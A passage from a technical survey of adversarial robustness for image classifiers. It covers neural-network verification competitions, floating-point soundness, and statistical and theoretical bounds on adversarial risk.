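An annual competition tests verifiers on common problems and hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, runs relaxations on a graphics processor and adds branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that uses similar relaxations without branch and bound proved 544. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded mistakes.

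α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for the largest network in the competition, VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of these were easier to prove because they let the adversary change only a single pixel. Much smaller networks can be harder. For two transformer image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved robustness at an L-infinity limit of 1/255 for only 123 of the 200 images left after the organizers removed easy cases. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 problems on traffic-sign networks whose weights are almost all +1 or −1, though attacks found errors in 36 of them.

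Ladner and colleagues also give results for six networks trained to be easy to certify. The verifier could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and L-infinity limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
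| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 2/255, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, possibly because of the time limit. If every undecided image is safe, the wide network's robust accuracy is 74.6%, while the standard network's is at most 72.6%.

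At 8/255 the verifier left very few images undecided, so the low certified accuracy is due to the networks themselves. Even a perfect verifier couldn't certify more than 36.8% of images for the standard network. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reaches about twice that, with 74% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at the same limit. Nobody has proved that figure, but the networks with proofs sacrifice clean accuracy, which is only 57%, and are much less robust than the 74% network appears to be.

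Bugs in the software that produces a certificate can also make it wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 such failures, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, and even α,β-CROWN had one. False proofs can escape notice because the competition accepts a proof unless another tool produces a counterexample. On the two transformer networks, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, while the next best tool reported 123. This may be a real advance, but the test was poorly suited to exposing false proofs because its designers had removed every image for which they could find a counterexample. Another set of problems now includes hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs.

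### Proofs about networks that round

Most proofs concern an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. In single precision, a common number format, computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0, because the format can't store 2^24 + 1. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

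Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and still be wrong about the deployed one. They built networks with a hidden component that detects the precision or order of operations. The ideal network behaves well, but on particular hardware or software the component activates and changes the network's outputs. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Running a verifier with more precise arithmetic doesn't help, because it still analyses the ideal network.

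These networks were built to deceive, but in an ordinary network rounding usually changes the scores very little, so the problem mainly affects inputs whose lowest score in the ball is close to zero. It matters more when the person who supplies the network has a reason to cheat. Rounding also means that the two bounds may refer to slightly different networks, so an attack on the deployed network can find a real error for an input that has a valid certificate for the ideal one.

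The competition has faced the same difficulty. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits slightly, within a set tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026, the changed input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organizers recomputed the network's output with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the condition for an error by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

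Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding errors have a known limit that a proof can account for. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for certificates that use Lipschitz constants.

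## From the tested inputs to the whole population

Attacks and certificates bound the share of tested inputs that have an error in their ball. Adversarial risk is a probability over all the inputs that could arrive, and the tested inputs are only a sample of them.

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 fresh test inputs. An attack finds errors for 400 of them, a verifier certifies 450, and 150 stay undecided. The share of these inputs with an error in the ball is therefore between 40% and 55%.

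Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the average exceeds the mean by t or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²), and the same limit applies to falling short. Setting this probability to 5% gives

t = √(ln 20 / 2n),

which is 3.9 percentage points for n = 1,000. The adversarial risk is therefore at least 40% − 3.9% = 36.1%, and at most 55% + 3.9% = 58.9%. Each bound has 95% confidence, meaning that at most one sample in 20 would produce a wrong one.

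With a larger sample and the same shares, the bounds move closer together, but only up to a point.

| Test inputs | Sampling margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 36.1% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 38.8% | 56.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 39.6% | 55.4% |

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of tested inputs. The 15-point gap between 40% and 55% comes from search error, which only a stronger attack or verifier can reduce.

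Hoeffding's inequality works for any distribution and is somewhat cautious. A normal approximation gives about 37.5% and 57.6% for the 1,000 inputs.

### Joint confidence and reused test sets

Each bound can fail with a probability of up to 5%, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. For a joint confidence of 95%, the evaluator can limit each bound's chance of failure to 2.5%, which widens the range to 35.7–59.3%.

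These guarantees require the evaluator to fix the network before drawing the test inputs, but the attack and the verifier can change afterwards. An attack's error rate can't exceed the share of test inputs with an error in the ball, and that share depends only on the network and the sample. An evaluator can therefore try a hundred attacks on the same inputs, keep the best one, and still use the 3.9-point margin. Pooling certificates also leaves the guarantees valid, for the same reason.

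Choosing a network by its test score can invalidate the upper bound on its risk. Suppose a team tests 100 networks on the same 1,000 inputs and picks the one with the lowest share of uncertified inputs. That network probably benefited from luck. Each network's bound has a 5% chance of failing, and across 100 networks these chances could add up to more than 100%, so the original bound guarantees nothing for the chosen network. An upper bound that holds for all 100 networks at once needs a margin of √(ln 2,000 / 2,000), or 6.2 points, which raises the bound from 58.9% to 61.2%.

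Even this correction assumes that the team listed its candidate networks in advance. If the team designs each new network in response to earlier scores, the list depends on the test inputs, and the simplest remedy is to test on a fresh sample. Researchers have reused the CIFAR-10 test images for years.

The calculation gives informative numbers for a deep network of any size, as long as the inputs are fresh and come from the same distribution as those the network will receive in use.

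### Robust on the training set only

Training examples can't replace fresh inputs, because the network has been fitted to them. The robust generalization gap is the adversarial risk minus the average worst-case loss on the training examples, and it can be very large. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a CIFAR-10 network, trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, whose robust accuracy was about 96% on the training images but only 47% on the test images. Later methods reached about 80% on training images and 60% on test images, according to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022). All these figures come from attacks, so the true gaps may be somewhat different.

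One explanation is a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two normally distributed classes with opposite means. The classes are much like those in the 100-feature example, except that the learner has to estimate the means. The d features have an average squared mean of 1, and each has a standard deviation σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example is then enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error.

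Robustness takes more examples. For an L-infinity limit ε of up to 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for an adversarial risk of at most 1%, though one example still suffices when ε is very small. They also proved that with σ at the top of its range, any learning algorithm given fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has an expected adversarial risk of almost 50%, which a classifier that ignores its input can also achieve.

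A case with 10,000 features shows why. Each feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each example by its label, averages the results, and uses that average as the classifier's weights. The table gives approximate errors.

| Training examples | Clean error | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | 53% |
| 2 | practically 0% | 8% |
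| 4 | practically 0% | 0.04% |

With one example, each weight is a signal of size 1 plus noise of size 5. On a clean input, the effects of the noise mostly cancel across 10,000 features. An attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so nothing cancels. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, so n must grow with ε²σ² to keep the drop in score below the signal. Since σ² can be as large as √d, this gives the theorem's ε²√d.

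The need for extra data depends on the distribution. In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, every feature is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first replaces each feature with its sign does not, because a change smaller than 1 can't alter a sign. Unlike the rounding in the section on failed attacks, this step removes the errors. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a similar step to an MNIST network made it almost as robust at ε = 0.1 as the best networks of the time. The theorems leave their constants unspecified and concern artificial data, so we can't use them to predict how many photographs a deep network needs.

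Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, replied that much of the extra data doesn't need labels. They split the risk into ordinary errors and changes of prediction within the ball, and a learner can reduce these changes without labels. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that more training examples can improve or reduce robustly trained models' accuracy on unchanged inputs.

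### Bounds for every network in a class

Learning theory can also bound the gap without assuming a particular distribution. The correction for 100 candidate networks worked because its margin covered all of them at once. Training chooses from infinitely many networks, so theorists can't base the correction on a count and instead measure how flexible the whole class is.

Rademacher complexity is one such measure. Give each of the n training examples a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose losses agree best with the signs. The complexity is the average, over random signs, of that best agreement divided by n. It is high if the class can fit pure noise. For adversarial risk, the relevant loss is the highest one in each example's ball, and the result is called adversarial Rademacher complexity. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,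 every network in the class satisfies

adversarial risk ≤ training average + 2 × complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the last term is only 1.8 percentage points, so everything depends on the complexity.

For linear classifiers, Yin and colleagues determined the adversarial Rademacher complexity up to a constant factor. If the weights have an L2 norm of at most W, an L-infinity adversary adds at most εW√(d/n) to the ordinary complexity, where d is the number of features and n is the number of training examples. The √d appears because the adversary's effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which can be √d times their L2 norm, as it is in the 100-feature classifier. Limiting that sum instead of the L2 norm removes the √d from the added term. In their MNIST experiments, the gap between training and test error under attack grew with the number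 of features, and penalizing the sum reduced it.

They also proved that the complexity of a class of neural networks contains a term proportional to ε√(d/n). Complexity measures the flexibility of the whole class, so this result doesn't prove that any particular trained network has a large gap.

An upper bound for deep networks took longer. The usual proofs handle one layer at a time while holding the inputs fixed, but the worst input in a ball changes whenever the network does. Some researchers avoided the problem by replacing the worst-case loss with a surrogate, such as the loss after a gradient sign attack. Xiao and colleagues point out that the complexity of a surrogate doesn't bound the robust generalization gap. Their own bound uses the actual worst-case loss. For a network with l layers, width h and inputs of size at most B, the complexity is at most a constant times

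(B + ε) h √(l log l) M₁M₂…M_l / √n,

where M_j limits the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer j.

For example, with five layers of width 1,000, M_j = 10 for each layer, 60,000 training images, B + ε = 1, and a constant of 1, the formula gives more than a million, while the risk can't exceed 1. An M_j of 10 is not large, since a layer of that width that only copied its input would need a value of 32. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) had already called the earlier bounds vacuous in many settings. The new formula gives no useful number for a deep network in use, but it may still identify a factor that matters, because Xiao and colleagues found that networks with larger weight norms tended to have larger robust generalization gaps.

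### Learners that step outside the class

The VC dimension of a class of two-label classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees success with enough data, and the learner can pick the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors. A learner that always outputs a member of the class is called proper.

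In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that this simple method can fail against an adversary. They constructed a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it gets, even when some member of the class has zero adversarial risk.

The difficulty arises even with three points, A, B and C, whose balls don't overlap and whose correct label is +1. The class has three classifiers. Each answers +1 everywhere except at one hidden point, which lies in the ball of A for one classifier, of B for another and of C for the third. Suppose the data come from A and B in equal shares, and the learner has seen one example, A. It can reject the classifier with a flaw near A, but it can't tell which of the other two to choose. The classifier with a flaw near C has no adversarial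 risk on these data, while the one with a flaw near B has a risk of 50%. A learner allowed to choose a classifier outside the class can avoid the problem by answering +1 everywhere.

More examples would settle this small case. To defeat every sample size, Montasser and colleagues combined infinitely many larger versions into one class.

They prove that a finite VC dimension always suffices if the learner may output a classifier from outside the class. Their learner trains many classifiers on small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote, arranged so that most of the classifiers are right at every point of every training ball. The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, although the theorem gives a much smaller number for linear classifiers.

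A finite VC dimension isn't necessary for robust learning, however. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers are worth considering, and one example is enough to choose between them, even when the class contains every possible classifier.

These theorems are about whether learning is possible. Yin and colleagues note that the VC dimension usually depends on the number of parameters. For a network with millions of parameters and 50,000 training images, the bound would therefore be far above 1. The learner also needs classifiers with no error anywhere in the training balls, which nobody can reliably check for large networks.

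### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, longer training usually improves test performance or at least does little harm. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that with adversarial training, the attack error on test images falls and then rises, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives test errors under PGD.

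| Dataset | L-infinity limit | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so its sampling margin is about 1.2 points, which is too small to explain a rise of 8.2 points. With L2 limits, the rise was between 1.2 and 5.7 points on the three smaller datasets and 31.8 points on ImageNet. Larger networks reached lower errors but also overfitted.

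The choice of when to stop training had distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES's reported error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a clear advance over plain adversarial training, came from a network saved before training ended. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with the same architecture and attack had an error of 42.3% when stopped at its best point.

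Those best points were chosen on the test set, and this kind of reuse invalidates a confidence bound. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop training a smaller network than the one in the table. The resulting network had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set. Selection on the test set therefore lowered the measured error by only 0.2 percentage points, far less than the worst case that a correction for many candidates has to allow for.

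Training to the end with penalties on large weights, or with either of two ways of altering the training images, did not beat early stopping. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which reduced the error to 40.2%. This fits Zhai and colleagues' argument about unlabelled data.

Robust overfitting is not inevitable in principle. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that infinitely many large networks fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still have a low adversarial risk, provided the classes are well separated and certain other conditions hold. They also conclude that some robust generalization gap is unavoidable. Their proof constructs the networks, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find one. The measurements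 by Rice and colleagues are more informative about actual networks. However, these are attack errors, so they give only lower bounds on the risk, ignoring sampling error.

### Risk bounds without a test set

For some simpler models, the training data alone can give useful bounds. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) starts with support vector regression, which predicts a number by drawing a band around a curve. The prediction is wrong if the true value falls outside the band. Adversarial risk is the probability that some allowed change moves a data point outside it.

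Their method counts the training points that meet at least one of two conditions:

- some allowed change would move the point outside the band;
- the point, or one of the changed versions used in training, lies exactly on the edge of the band.

The points on the edge determine where the band lies, so including them in the count helps measure how closely the band has been fitted to the data. A formula then turns the count into lower and upper bounds on the adversarial risk. These bounds hold with a chosen confidence for almost any distribution, even if training considered only a few of the possible changes.

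One example uses 500 training points and 99.99% confidence. With a higher penalty, the band leaves fewer training points outside.

| Training | Penalty for points outside | Points counted | Bounds on adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | High | 24 | 1.6% to 11% |
| Ordinary | Low | 67 | 7.2% to 22% |
| With four changed versions of each point | High | 7 | 0% to 5.5% |
| With four changed versions of each point | Low | 32 | 2.5% to 13% |

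Robust training reduced the bounds but widened the band, which makes the predictions less precise.

These intervals are surprisingly narrow. If an evaluator had 500 fresh test points and 24 of them failed, Hoeffding's inequality at the same joint confidence would put the failure rate between 0% and 14.8%. Campi and colleagues get 1.6% to 11% without any test points.

The theory extends to a broad family of methods that learn by solving a similar optimization problem. It gives no bound for a typical deep network, because gradient descent may not find the exact optimum that the argument relies on. The count also requires checking every training point's whole perturbation set, which for a deep network means verifying each one.

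### When the surrogate has the wrong minimum

Even unlimited data would not guarantee a low adversarial risk if training minimized the wrong quantity. Adversarial training minimizes a surrogate loss, instead of the 0-1 loss, at the worst point in each ball. A surrogate is adversarially consistent if the adversarial risk always approaches its minimum when the surrogate's average worst-case value approaches its own minimum.

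The common convex losses are consistent in ordinary two-class learning. (A function is convex if a line segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph.) But *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) recounts earlier proofs that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution.

In a simple counterexample, inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius ε around a central point, and the labels +1 and −1 are equally likely everywhere. A classifier outputs a score and answers +1 if the score is positive. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an adversarial risk of 50%, the lowest possible. A classifier that scores +0.01 everywhere except at the centre, where it scores −0.01, has a risk of 100%, because the adversary can move any input with label +1 to the centre, and inputs with label −1 are already misclassified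 almost everywhere.

The table compares this classifier with two constant ones. Unlike logistic loss, the capped margin loss is not convex. It is 1 for an error and falls to 0 as the score for the correct label rises to 1.

| Score | Worst-case logistic loss | Worst-case capped loss | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.693 | 1 | 50% |
| +1 everywhere | 0.813 | 0.5 | 50% |
| +0.01, but −0.01 at the centre | 0.698 | 1 | 100% |

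The classifier with the exception at the centre has almost the lowest possible logistic loss, lower than that of the classifier that confidently answers +1. Moving the first classifier's scores closer to zero would bring its loss arbitrarily close to the minimum of 0.693, while its risk stayed at 100%. The capped loss ranks the two classifiers correctly, because a confident answer has a lower average capped loss than a score of zero when both labels are equally likely. This property is what makes a loss adversarially consistent. Convex losses can't have it, because the average of their values at +s and −s is never below their value at zero.

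Frank calls such distributions atypical. If the data have a probability density, the usual convex losses are consistent whenever the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk is essentially unique. It is not unique in the counterexample, because always answering +1 and always answering −1 are equally good, but mixtures of the two can be much worse. Suggala and colleagues had already shown that their results on minimizing standard and adversarial risk together also hold for logistic loss, provided that the label probabilities stay away from 50%, a condition the counterexample violates everywhere.

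Consistency alone gives no rate, so the surrogate risk could be very close to its minimum while the adversarial risk was still far from its own. Frank's new bounds limit how far. Suppose that after the best possible attack, the probability of each label is at least α away from 50% at every point. The excess adversarial risk is then at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk, where "excess" means the amount above the minimum. For logistic loss and α = 25%, the constant is 20, so training to within 0.001 of the lowest surrogate risk leaves at most 2 percentage points of excess adversarial risk. At α = 5%, the constant is more than 500.

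Another bound covers cases where label probabilities come arbitrarily close to 50%, as with overlapping normal distributions. For a single feature with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, the bound weakens as ε approaches 0.2 and fails at 0.2, because an adversary who can shift the feature that far can make the two classes look identical.

All these rates assume two classes and compare a classifier with the best of all possible functions, whose surrogate risk nobody knows for real photographs, so they can't give the excess risk of a deep network in use. One step in Frank's proofs is easier to apply. An error anywhere in the ball makes the worst-case logistic loss at least 0.693, so the adversarial risk is at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.693. The same argument works for cross-entropy with ten classes, since a wrong answer means that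 the correct class has a probability of at most one half. If the average worst-case loss were 0.1, the adversarial risk would be at most 14.4%. The loss that PGD finds can't establish this bound, because an imperfect search underestimates the worst-case loss just as it underestimates the error.

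## The lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach

An adversarial risk of 30% might be far above the lowest risk any classifier can reach, or close to it. Under the corrupted-instance definition, which compares each answer with the original label, zero risk can be impossible even with unlimited data and perfect training. If two inputs from different classes are less than 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the point halfway between them. The classifier can give only one answer there, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. Pydi and Jog note that zero risk is possible only if the classes are at least 2ε apart.

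### Moving inputs and moving distributions

The formula for R(ε) describes an adversary who moves each input separately to the worst point in its ball. We can also describe an adversary who reshapes the distributions of both classes, moving no input more than ε.

The infinity-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the farthest any probability mass must move to turn one into the other. If half of a class sits at 1 and half at 3, and the adversary moves these halves to 1.2 and 2.9, the distance between the original and moved distributions is 0.2, the larger of the two movements, rather than their average of 0.15.

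Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of the two classes, and let P₀ and P₁ be the probabilities of drawing each class. The distribution-based adversarial risk is

max over p′₀, p′₁ of [ P₀ · p′₀(f answers 1) + P₁ · p′₁(f answers 0) ],

where p′₀ and p′₁ are within ε of p₀ and p₁. This is the ordinary error rate on the worst shifted population.

The two adversaries can cause the same error rate. The population adversary can cause at least as many errors because moving every input to its worst point is one way of rearranging the distribution. It can't cause more, because an input can only be moved to an error if there is one within ε of its starting point, and R(ε) already counts that input. The population adversary may also split the inputs at a single point at random, moving half to the left and half to the right, but this causes no more errors than moving them all to the worst point.

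Turning this argument into a proof requires some conditions. Pydi and Jog compare R(ε) with the risk when the distributions are shifted, when a fixed rule assigns each input a new position, and when the rule may choose that position at random.

| Loss | Condition | Versions that equal R(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1, two classes | The inputs labelled 1 form a Borel set | Shifted distributions, fixed rule |
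| 0-1, two classes, numerical inputs | The inputs labelled 1 form a Lebesgue measurable set | Shifted distributions |
| General | The loss is Borel measurable | Shifted distributions |
| General | The loss is upper semi-continuous | Shifted distributions, fixed rule, random rule |

Borel sets are the sets one can build from open sets in countably many steps, and Lebesgue measurable sets are those with a well-defined volume. An upper semi-continuous loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps, so the adversary can always choose a point where the loss is highest.

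These conditions are needed because probability theory can't assign a probability to every set. R(ε) is the probability of the set of inputs within ε of an error. This set is a union of balls, usually infinitely many, with one around each error. Pydi and Jog show that the union may not be a Borel set even when the errors form one, in which case R(ε) is undefined under the usual definition. They solve this by extending probability to a slightly larger family of sets that always contains these unions.

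An easier fix is to count every input whose distance from the set of errors is at most ε, but this can count too many. Suppose the errors lie strictly between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.5. The input −0.5 is at distance 0.5 from the set of errors, so it is counted, but the adversary can move it only as far as 0, which is not an error. If the inputs have a probability density, these borderline inputs have probability zero, so counting them doesn't change the risk.

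The problem doesn't arise for a two-class network with a continuous score, because the inputs with positive scores form an open set. Pydi and Jog accept that ignoring the problem may be harmless in applied work, but they report that doing so has led to incorrect proofs in theoretical papers.

### Pairing inputs that no classifier can separate

The lowest possible risk depends on how many inputs the adversary can make indistinguishable. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved that for two equally likely classes

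lowest risk = ½ (1 − D).

When all the probability in one class is paired with all the probability in the other, D is the smallest possible share in pairs more than 2ε apart. Finding D is an optimal transport problem in which each unit of probability counts as 0 if it moves by at most 2ε and as 1 if it moves further.

Suppose class 0 has points at 0 and 1, class 1 has points at 1.5 and 4, all four points are equally likely, and ε = 0.5. An adversary can make two points indistinguishable only if they are at most 1 apart, and the only such pair from different classes is 1 and 1.5. The best pairing therefore matches 1 with 1.5 and 0 with 4. The distant pair, 0 and 4, holds half of the probability, so D = ½ and the lowest risk is ½ × (1 − ½) = 1/4.

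The adversary can move the points at 1 and 1.5 to 1.25, so every classifier fails on at least one of the four points and has a risk of at least 1/4. A classifier that outputs 0 for inputs up to 1.5 and 1 for larger inputs fails only on the point at 1.5, so its risk is exactly 1/4, which confirms the result.

| ε | Best pairing | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | No close pairs | 0% |
| 0.25 to just below 1.5 | One close pair | 25% |
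| 1.5 or more | 0 with 1.5, and 1 with 4 | 50% |

At ε = 1.5, no classifier does better than one that ignores its input.

The adversary's plan in this example works even if the classifier's designer knows it in advance. Pydi and Jog (2022) proved that this is true in general for numerical inputs. The lowest adversarial risk is the same whether the adversary or the designer commits first, and it equals the lowest clean error on the worst pair of shifted distributions.

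The 2022 paper also covers classes that aren't equally common. The lowest risk is then the largest amount of probability in one class that we can pair with nearby probability in the other. If class 0 is three times as common as class 1, the point at 1.5 has a probability of 1/8, and we can pair all of it with part of the probability at 1, so the lowest risk at ε = 0.5 falls to 12.5%.

With more than two classes, checking only pairs of inputs can miss some of the overlap. Suppose the adversary can move three equally likely inputs, each from a different class, to the same point. Any classifier is right about at most one of them, so the risk is at least 2/3. Checking pairs shows only that the probabilities of classifying any two of the inputs correctly add up to at most 1, which gives a lower bound of 1/2. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for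 Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, explain that ignoring larger groups of inputs saves computation and still gives a valid lower bound, though it may be too low.

Their own results extend the method to other losses, including cross-entropy. In the four-point example, a classifier does best on the two overlapping points by giving each class a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.693 per point. It can give the correct class a probability of 100% on the other two, so the lowest average cross-entropy is 0.347. The 0-1 result gives a weaker lower bound on cross-entropy of 0.25.

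### The 100-feature example again

In the 100-feature example, an adversary can shift every feature towards zero by ε, which reduces the class means from ±0.2 to ±(0.2 − ε). Even a classifier designed for this attack has an error of at least Φ(10ε − 2), because the two shifted normal distributions overlap. The classifier that outputs the sign of the sum has exactly this adversarial risk, so no classifier does better for any ε up to 0.2.

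At ε = 0.2 the two shifted distributions are identical and the lowest risk is 50%. It stays at 50% for larger ε, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half of the time. The classifier that uses the sign of the sum has a risk of 84.1% at ε = 0.3. When two classes are equally likely, a risk above 50% can therefore always be reduced.

When features differ in strength, the best classifier can depend on ε. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the general case for normally distributed classes under an L-infinity limit. If the features are independent with standard deviation 1, the adversary makes every feature whose mean is at most ε in size useless and moves the other means ε closer to zero. Suppose we add one strong feature with a mean of ±1 to the 100 weak ones.

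| Classifier | Clean error | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights for clean inputs | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| Strong feature only | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach at ε = 0.2 is 21.2%, and reaching it requires ignoring the weak features and losing most of the clean accuracy.

They also calculated the lowest risk a learner can reach with a given number of training examples in a generalization of Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem. Their exact formula closes the logarithmic gap between the earlier upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed.

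### How a 1% error rate can become 50%

The error-region definition uses the true label of the changed input. The true rule makes no errors under this definition, so the lowest risk any classifier can reach is zero. But few classifiers are perfect, so we can ask how low the risk can be for one with a clean error of, say, 1%.

Diochnos and colleagues found the lowest adversarial risk a classifier can reach on uniformly random strings of n bits, given its clean error. A classifier with a clean error of 1% is wrong on some set containing 1% of all strings. An adversary who may flip up to r bits can cause an error on every string within r flips of that set. The classifier is most robust when the set has as few other strings as possible within r flips. An isoperimetric inequality from the 1960s implies that the best such set is a ball, for example the 1% of strings with the fewest ones.

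The number of ones in a random string has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2 = 50. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones lie at least 2.33 standard deviations, or about 117 ones, below the mean. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, and the adversary can push any of these into the error region by changing about 117 ones to zeros. The risk therefore rises from 1% to 50%. This is the best case for the classifier, and the risk is at least as high for any other error region of the same size.

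Most error regions are much easier to reach. If a classifier is wrong whenever the first seven bits are all 1, its clean error is 0.8%, but an adversary can cause an error on any input by flipping at most seven bits.

For large n, the number of flips that raises the risk from μ to μ′ is at most about

(√n / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)).

This is an approximation. Diochnos and colleagues proved a slightly weaker bound for every n, which gives 152 flips instead of 117. The table uses the approximation for 10,000 bits.

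| Clean error | Flips that raise the risk to 50% | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 117 | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 186 | 1.9% |
| 0.0001% | 238 | 2.4% |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the number of bit flips needed. The share of bits that must be flipped also shrinks as strings get longer. With a million bits and a clean error of 1%, flipping 0.12% of the bits is enough.

### Errors on a sphere

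*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for points on high-dimensional spheres. The researchers trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere, where the correct answer is always the same, found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on that sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

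On this sphere, errors covering a given area are farthest from other points on average when they form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In any fixed direction, the coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. A cap containing 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, at about 0.10, so most points are only about that far from an error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible for each network's error rate. These networks could become substantially more robust only by making fewer errors.

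Robustness is still possible on this task. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so the lowest corrupted-instance risk is zero for any ε below 0.15. One network with quadratic activations, which suit the task well, reached a perfect solution with unlimited training data. When it was trained on a million examples, most of the 500 coefficients that determine its boundary were wrong, although its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion.

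*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) extended these results to any concentrated distribution. A distribution is concentrated if almost all points lie within a short distance b of any set that contains at least half the probability.

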